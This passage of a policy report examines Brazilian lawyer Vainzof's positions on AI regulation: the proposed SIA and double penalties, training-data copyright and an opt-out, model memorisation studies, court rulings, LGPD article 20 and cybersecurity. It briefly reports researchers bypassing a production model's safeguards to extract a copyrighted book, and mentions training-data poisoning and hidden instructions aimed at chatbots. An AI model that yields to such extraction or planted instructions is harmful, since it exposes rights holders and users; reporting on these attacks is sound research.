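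Vainzof replied that the law's minimum requirements and the council's guidelines would prevent this. But Clara Iglesias Keller, another member, had pointed out that councils in Brazil's public administration traditionally advise and cannot bind anyone. If the health authority ignored the guidelines, Vainzof's council could do little about it. He did not answer her directly, though he had only three minutes for everyone's questions.

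Not all business representatives shared Vainzof's preference for a weak central authority. Andriei Gutierrez, who spoke for a digital business association that day and for FecomercioSP three years later, accepted more of the criticism. He said some regulators might set standards too low and others too high, and suggested an interministerial committee with legal powers, perhaps including the power to classify risks.

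Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil criticized the reliance on self-regulation, calling dependence on codes of conduct a crutch. He said responsive regulation had always included the power to punish. He also said it was hard to make work in countries where civil society had little money and corporate lobbying was strong. Vainzof's scheme kept civil liability in the courts, but its only penalties were those in existing sectoral laws.

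He also thought Brazil should follow the Marco Civil da Internet more than the LGPD. Fabricio da Mota Alves, the moderator, answered that the Marco Civil was an excellent law with a flawed system of penalties, because it named no body to apply them and courts had ended up doing so. This reply damaged Vainzof's case, because he wanted legal certainty, and case-by-case enforcement by judges provides little of it.

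Estela Aranha raised perhaps the most practical objection, that only ten sectors of the economy had regulatory agencies and most consumer transactions fell outside them. Vainzof had included the consumer secretariat on his list, so shops would have had some supervision. But that body enforces consumer law and has no particular expertise in AI.

### The SIA and double penalties

The proposed SIA has much in common with Vainzof's design. *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (Palma, 2025), a law professor's opinion commissioned by Data Privacy Brasil, rejects a single "super agency" because no one body could understand every use of AI. Sectoral authorities would write specific rules for their fields, and companies could adopt codes of good practice. The main difference is that the ANPD would issue binding general rules and fully regulate activities that have no other regulator.

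| | Vainzof's 2022 design | SIA in the two bills |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for a sector | Its existing regulator | Its existing regulator, within the ANPD's general rules |
| Sectors without a regulator | No specific solution | ANPD |
| Coordination | Advisory council under the science ministry | ANPD, with strategic guidelines from a council of ministries |
| Role for business | Seats on the council; codes of conduct | Codes of good practice |
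| Penalties | Those in existing sectoral laws | New penalties as well |

The SIA therefore deals with Aranha's objection, but Vainzof's client may not welcome the solution. Many of FecomercioSP's members are general retailers, so they would come under the central authority that he had argued against. In 2022, however, he praised the ANPD for working well with other authorities and accepted that self-regulation could still have a role if Congress chose a central body.

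The ANPD had lobbied for a leading role. In *PL 2338* (2024), its comments on the bill, it argued that it was suited to the role because data protection already extends across the public and private sectors. Kaufman disagreed. In June 2024 she pointed to the ANPD's difficulties as a regulator and suggested a secretariat that would rotate among the SIA's members. In later slides, she proposed that ministries supervise sectors without an agency, provided their staff were trained.

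The government backed the ANPD as regulator in its companion bill, PL 6237/2025. A February 2026 law on the ANPD's status as an agency also created a career track for its regulatory staff, which may ease Kaufman's concern about capacity but not about expertise.

The companion bill adds a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence and two committees of experts and civil society representatives, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. Up to five ministries and the ANPD would sit on the council, which would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and sectoral authorities to implement, according to the text reproduced by the IAB. This would give the council more authority than the one Vainzof wanted, but would also give ministers more influence over regulators. Business had sought a stronger voice in the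 system during the Senate stage, when Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed three seats in the SIA for business confederations, according to the Senado Federal report on late amendments.

Vainzof's remaining worry was *bis in idem*, or punishing someone twice for the same thing. If a shop's credit software misused customers' data and treated some of them unfairly, the ANPD could fine the shop under the LGPD and again under the AI law, and a consumer authority could add a third fine. The LGPD already allows fines of up to 50 million reais per infraction, the same maximum as the AI bill, so the total could be large.

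Brazilian law already reduces the risk of excessive fines. Since 2018, a general statute on how to apply the law has required authorities setting a penalty to take into account earlier penalties of the same kind for the same facts. But the shop would still have to defend itself in several proceedings.

Removing the AI penalties altogether, as Vainzof wanted, could leave sectoral regulators unable to punish a company that skipped an impact assessment, because the company might have broken no consumer or banking rule. Palma suggests that authorities coordinate their decisions and have procedures for resolving conflicts between them. Congress could also let only one authority fine a company for any given conduct, which would answer most of Vainzof's complaint while keeping penalties for duties that exist only in the AI law.

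## Training data, automated decisions and cybersecurity

Copyright was one of the few subjects on which Vainzof had told senators that Brazil needed new law. The copyright proposal he presented to the Chamber's special committee in September 2025 was much more permissive than the text the Senate had passed.

### The case for an opt-out

Vainzof based his argument on how language models learn. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. Training moves the numbers for "king" close to those for "queen" and away from those for "banana". He argued that a model learns only such statistical patterns and does not keep individual works, and that each work affects the result too little for anyone to trace an output back to it. He therefore thought it wrong to treat training like the use of a particular song, article or book, and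 wanted infringement judged by what a system produces.

Under Vainzof's proposal, developers could train on anything publicly available on the internet unless the rights holder had opted out. Those who opted out could sell licences, directly or through databases. Developers would publish summaries of the types of material they had used. He said human creativity should be paid for, but warned that strict rules would be unaffordable for start-ups, drive AI centres abroad and make models less accurate.

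The bill lets only bodies such as universities, museums and libraries mine protected works without permission, provided they obtained the works lawfully and have no commercial purpose. In *Audiência Pública*, Schirru quoted this article of the bill and asked what it meant for journalism.

Creators' groups had asked for more in April 2024, when the record companies' association, Pro-Música Brasil (2024), and the IAB wrote to senators on behalf of organisations in music, film, publishing, drama and journalism.

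| | Vainzof's proposal | Bill passed by the Senate | Creators' letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial training | Allowed on public data unless the holder opts out | Holder can prohibit it | Only with prior authorisation |
| Payment | If the holder opts out and sells a licence | Developer must pay for protected works it uses | Always |
| Disclosure | Summary of types of material | Summary of protected content | Enough for holders to monitor use |
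| Liability | For outputs that infringe | Ordinary civil liability rules | Strict, with the burden of proof on developers |

Both sides accept that tracing is hard. According to the letter, generative AI often makes it difficult to identify the works used, and the creators concluded that they needed control before training starts. This difficulty supports their conclusion better than Vainzof's, because a developer can record which works it uses for training without knowing how much each one contributes to the output. Some tracing is also possible. In 2025 the research institute Ai2 released OLMoTrace, which finds passages in its open models' training data that match an output word for word. The tool can't measure the influence of a work that the output doesn't copy.

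Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo who took a middle position in slides for the same committee, wanted authors to share in the value companies earn from generative AI. A levy on revenue, for example, would not require anyone to trace outputs, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the money.

An opt-out also reverses the usual default in copyright. The constitution gives authors the exclusive right to use their works, as the culture ministry's Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais pointed out in *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025). Brazilian law has exceptions, and Vainzof relied on the Superior Court of Justice's test for them. The use must be a special case, must not interfere with normal exploitation of the work and must not cause the author unjustified harm. The creators' letter cites the same test as a reason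 to keep exceptions narrow.

Vainzof's proposal may not meet the second condition. It assumes that rights holders can sell training licences, so selling them is arguably part of the normal exploitation of a work, and free commercial training interferes with it. His argument about start-ups is stronger, since a small company can't negotiate with millions of website owners. But the owners of the most valuable archives would probably opt out and license them to whoever could pay most, so big companies would keep part of their advantage.

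By July 2026 the Chamber was considering a third possibility, which IAB's *Indicação 76/2026* (2026) discusses, of removing the bill's entire copyright section (articles 62 to 66). This would spare developers the new duty to pay, but it would not create the opt-out Vainzof advocates. The 1998 copyright law has no explicit exception for AI training, so developers would have to wait for the courts to decide whether they needed permission.

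### How much a model can memorise

Vainzof accepted that models can memorise some passages, but said this happens on a small scale and generally with rare content. He cited *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which defines memorisation through compression. If having the model lets someone encode a text in fewer bits, the model contains information about that text. Morris and colleagues then subtract what a model with good general knowledge of the language could have predicted, and call the remainder "unintended memorization".

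To find the upper limit, they trained small models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. As they added data, memorisation rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). With real text, models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to rely more on general patterns. Vainzof described this change fairly accurately. He also told deputies that the limit left room for some exact fragments but not for whole books, which does not follow from the figure.

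At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much, so the model could not have stored all of it. But a 100,000-word novel takes up about 0.6 megabytes as plain text, so the model would have room for about 6,000 such novels, even uncompressed. In practice it would store fewer, because it needs much of that capacity for other things.

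The 3.6 figure is one of several estimates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits based on earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits in a different set-up. At 0.8 bits, the same model would still have room for about 1,300 novels. The average also can't show whether the model has stored a particular book.

Another experiment by Morris and colleagues supports Vainzof better. They gave models the beginning of a passage from the training data and checked whether the models continued it exactly. Models trained on very little text always did. With enough training text, the success rate fell to about the rate for passages the models had never seen, which suggests they were guessing well rather than recalling the text. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates first, and models memorise repeated text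 more easily. Popular books and songs appear online in many copies and quotations, so famous works may be at greater risk than the rare content Vainzof mentioned.

Tests on real books support this. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but that one of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely (*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, 2025). Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues later reported that they had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extracted nearly all of the same Harry Potter book (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

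Vainzof is therefore probably right about most works but wrong about some of the most valuable ones. Policing outputs could still deal with many of these cases, because a company that runs a chatbot can filter out long quotations. It works less well for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the filter.

Compliance with his opt-out would also be hard to prove. Morris and colleagues also tested whether someone can tell from a model's behaviour that its training data included a given text. They predict that for modern models, which train on huge amounts of data, their standard test would do no better than guessing on a typical text. An author who had opted out would therefore usually be unable to tell from the model whether the developer had complied. A summary that lists only types of material, such as "news articles", wouldn't help either, because authors couldn't tell from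 it whether their own work was used. For the opt-out to work, developers would have to keep records of their sources and let an authority inspect them.

### The Anthropic case and later rulings

Vainzof's main legal example was a June 2025 ruling in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. Judge William Alsup compared AI training to reading and said it would be unthinkable to charge people each time they remembered a book or drew on it to write something new. Vainzof acknowledged that the judge had also found it unlawful for Anthropic to build a permanent library of pirated books.

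After that second finding, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The agreement became public on 5 September 2025, four days before Vainzof addressed the deputies, but his slides do not mention it. The settlement concerned how the company had obtained its copies and did not make training itself unlawful. A rule about outputs would not cover how copies are obtained, and the authors had not even claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. Pirated books may also be "publicly available" online, so Vainzof's proposal would need the condition of lawful access that the bill and EU law both contain.

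Vainzof saw a tendency towards fair use (the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission), though he noted that the US Copyright Office had set out arguments on both sides. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria rejected the comparison with human learning because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works. This is also a good answer to Vainzof, who made the same comparison.

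European courts then disagreed about whether AI models store the works used to train them. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store its training pictures. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as reproduction. It also held that the EU exception for text and data mining, the source of the opt-out Vainzof admired, did not cover such memorisation. The Munich decision was open to appeal, but it shows that a training exception with an opt-out may not protect a developer whose model can reproduce the works.

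### Personal data and article 20

Public web pages often contain personal data, so a copyright exception alone would not make training on them lawful. Data protection is Vainzof's older field, and he wrote the chapter on the LGPD's first six articles, which cover its scope, definitions and principles, for a commentary edited by Viviane Nóbrega Maldonado and Renato Opice Blum. He also represents business on the national data protection council, which advises the ANPD. In May 2024, as executive secretary of Fórum Empresarial, he signed its *Contribuição acerca do Texto Preliminar da CTIA* (2024), in which 24 business organisations urged caution over the AI bill.

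The LGPD requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as consent or the company's legitimate interest. It also protects data that people have made public. In July 2024 the ANPD suspended Meta's use of Brazilians' public posts to train AI. It doubted that legitimate interest was a suitable basis, particularly for sensitive data, and criticised Meta for telling users too little and making it hard to object. At the end of August it let Meta resume under a compliance plan that required the company to inform users, make objecting simpler and exclude minors' data.

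The result resembles the opt-out Vainzof later proposed for copyright, and the ANPD achieved it without an AI law. This is perhaps the best evidence for his view that existing laws can govern AI. But Meta did not have to provide a usable way to object until the ANPD intervened, so an opt-out needs an authority willing to enforce it.

Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions made solely by a computer that affect their interests, such as a refusal of credit. The company must also explain its criteria, subject to trade secrets. The original 2018 law required a human to do the review, but a 2019 amendment removed this requirement. A company can therefore have another program review a credit refusal. If the customer's income is recorded incorrectly, the second program may make the same mistake.

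European law generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made by automation alone. Where it permits such decisions, people can usually obtain human intervention. Maranhão and a co-author argue that Brazil's right to review distinguishes the LGPD from the EU approach. Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *"Falhas de IA" e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, examine why human involvement might be necessary. One reason is that a system can make errors, but people may also want a human to consider circumstances that the program did not account for.

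Vainzof seems to think that human supervision should depend on the situation. At a hearing on 8 October 2025, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), he said people must not lose their agency over AI, and that Brazil needed to work out how to combine delegation with supervision where relevant. This fits his earlier objection to a right to human participation for every system. His remarks do not settle whether a person should carry out the review when a customer requests one under article 20.

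The ANPD may settle part of that question. Lucas Costa dos Anjos, who coordinates its technology and research work, told the same hearing that article 20 was on its regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. He thought the ANPD could define when humans should intervene, without waiting for the AI bill. The agency was also choosing companies for a sandbox on algorithmic transparency, due to run until the end of 2026. He suggested that the ANPD and companies develop a joint method for data protection reports and algorithmic impact assessments, which would address some of Vainzof's complaints about paperwork. But he said the agency still needed its own career staff and adequate funding.

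### AI in cybercrime

Vainzof's Fiesp slides on AI in cybercrime almost certainly come from a CTIA hearing on that subject on 31 October 2023. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023) lists him as a speaker for Fiesp, and the slides cite principles that the G7 published one day before the hearing. Most of his seven suggestions concerned how to regulate AI. The others called for a national plan with investment and training, and for digital sovereignty and international cooperation agreements, but none of the seven was a specific measure against crime.

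In October 2025, again for Fiesp, Vainzof spoke at greater length about crime, describing how criminals use AI to write phishing messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. In Hong Kong, an employee transferred US$25.6 million after a video meeting in which the supposed executives were all deepfakes. AI systems also create new weaknesses, according to the Senado Federal's transcript. An attacker can plant harmful examples in training data or hide instructions in text that a chatbot reads. Employees using AI tools without their company's approval are another risk.

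Some of his figures for the cost of cybercrime are doubtful. He said it cost 14% of the world's GDP and cited an estimate of 18% for Brazil. In June 2026 he gave a global cost of up to 10.5 trillion, presumably in dollars, which is less than a tenth of world output. He also said digital scams could cost Brazil 100 billion reais a year, which is under 1% of its GDP. Scams are only one kind of cybercrime, but they are unlikely to be so small a part of the total. The 18% estimate is therefore probably too high, though the threat may still be serious.

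Vainzof presented a Fiesp survey of almost 300 companies, most of them micro or small. Only 7.7% had any AI governance, 57.3% had none and 35% said they did not use AI. He suspected that some in the last group used it unknowingly through their suppliers.

The survey is awkward for his wider case because he wanted most companies to follow good practice voluntarily, but about seven in eight of those that admitted using AI had no governance. It also suggests that small firms would struggle at first to meet detailed duties. Vainzof responded by pointing to free guides and courses from Fiesp and its sister organisation Ciesp, and said that basic precautions would prevent 98% of cyber incidents. He also sounded less hostile to the AI bill than in 2024, saying that it had improved a lot and was now quite mature.

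### A central authority for cybersecurity

Vainzof wants a central authority for cybersecurity. On 30 June 2026 he spoke by video for Fiesp and FecomercioSP at a Senate hearing on a proposed cybersecurity law, *PL 4752/2025* (Amin, 2025). He asked senators to combine it with the *Minuta de Lei Geral da Cibersegurança*, a draft by CNCiber, the government's advisory committee on cybersecurity, on which he represents business. He said the committee had voted unanimously for both a legal framework and a central body (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2026). *Nota Técnica para Integração Legislativa* (Aliança Multissetorial pela Cibersegurança Nacional, 2026) also favours combining the two texts.

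He set conditions that resemble his position on AI. Only critical infrastructure and essential services would have legal duties, while other companies would follow good practice. The authority would mainly coordinate, give technical help and prevent attacks. It should not punish a company twice for the same conduct, or assume a company was at fault just because it was attacked.

The committee's draft gives the authority more power than this description suggests. Malagutti, in *MLCiber (Senado) + LGCiber (CNCiber)*, says the authority would set minimum rules, check compliance and impose penalties. Sectoral regulators would add specific rules. IRIS's *Nota técnica* (2026) criticises the draft for not working out how these powers fit with those of the ANPD, the telecoms regulator Anatel and the central bank. Vainzof's own draft could therefore produce the double penalties he warned against.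 The *Nota técnica* also questions a power to order precautionary blocks of up to 72 hours.

Vainzof did not explain in his speech why cybersecurity needs a central authority when he had argued in 2022 that AI did not. A reasonable explanation is that an attack on one company can quickly spread to its suppliers and customers in other sectors, and many basic defences, such as installing updates, are the same across sectors. The right safeguards for AI vary more, for example between a hospital and a bank. He had also accepted central coordination of AI in the ten-point paper of 2023, so the difference is partly one of degree.

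Nine sectors already have cybersecurity rules, but Luca Belli, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, told senators that only Anatel and the central bank treat the subject as a priority and that nobody coordinates the regulators. That is another reason to create a central cybersecurity authority, but it also weakens the case for leaving AI regulation to sector regulators. A health or energy regulator that neglects cybersecurity because it has more urgent work might neglect AI for the same reason.

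The proposed authority also looks a lot like the SIA. Malagutti, the committee's executive secretary, told the hearing that the AI bill provided only for general coordination, without one body to set a general rule. But the ANPD can issue such rules under the SIA. Vainzof supported much the same arrangement for cybersecurity, so he would find it hard to reject it for AI on principle. He could still argue about which body should lead, or whether AI needs new penalties.

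Others were more cautious about centralisation. *Contribuições para a Discussão sobre o Marco Legal da Cibersegurança* (Getschko, 2026) cites a public note listing decentralised risk management among the best international practices. Demi Getschko heads NIC.br, which manages Brazil's internet domain and runs the incident response team CERT.br. He told senators that people would stop reporting security problems if the recipient did not protect their identity, so a new authority with powers to punish would have to keep their trust.

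The cybersecurity bill has made little progress. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4752, de 2025* (2026), its acting rapporteur left the Senate when Jorge Seif, the senator he was replacing, returned. The bill then went back to Seif, who still had to write the report.
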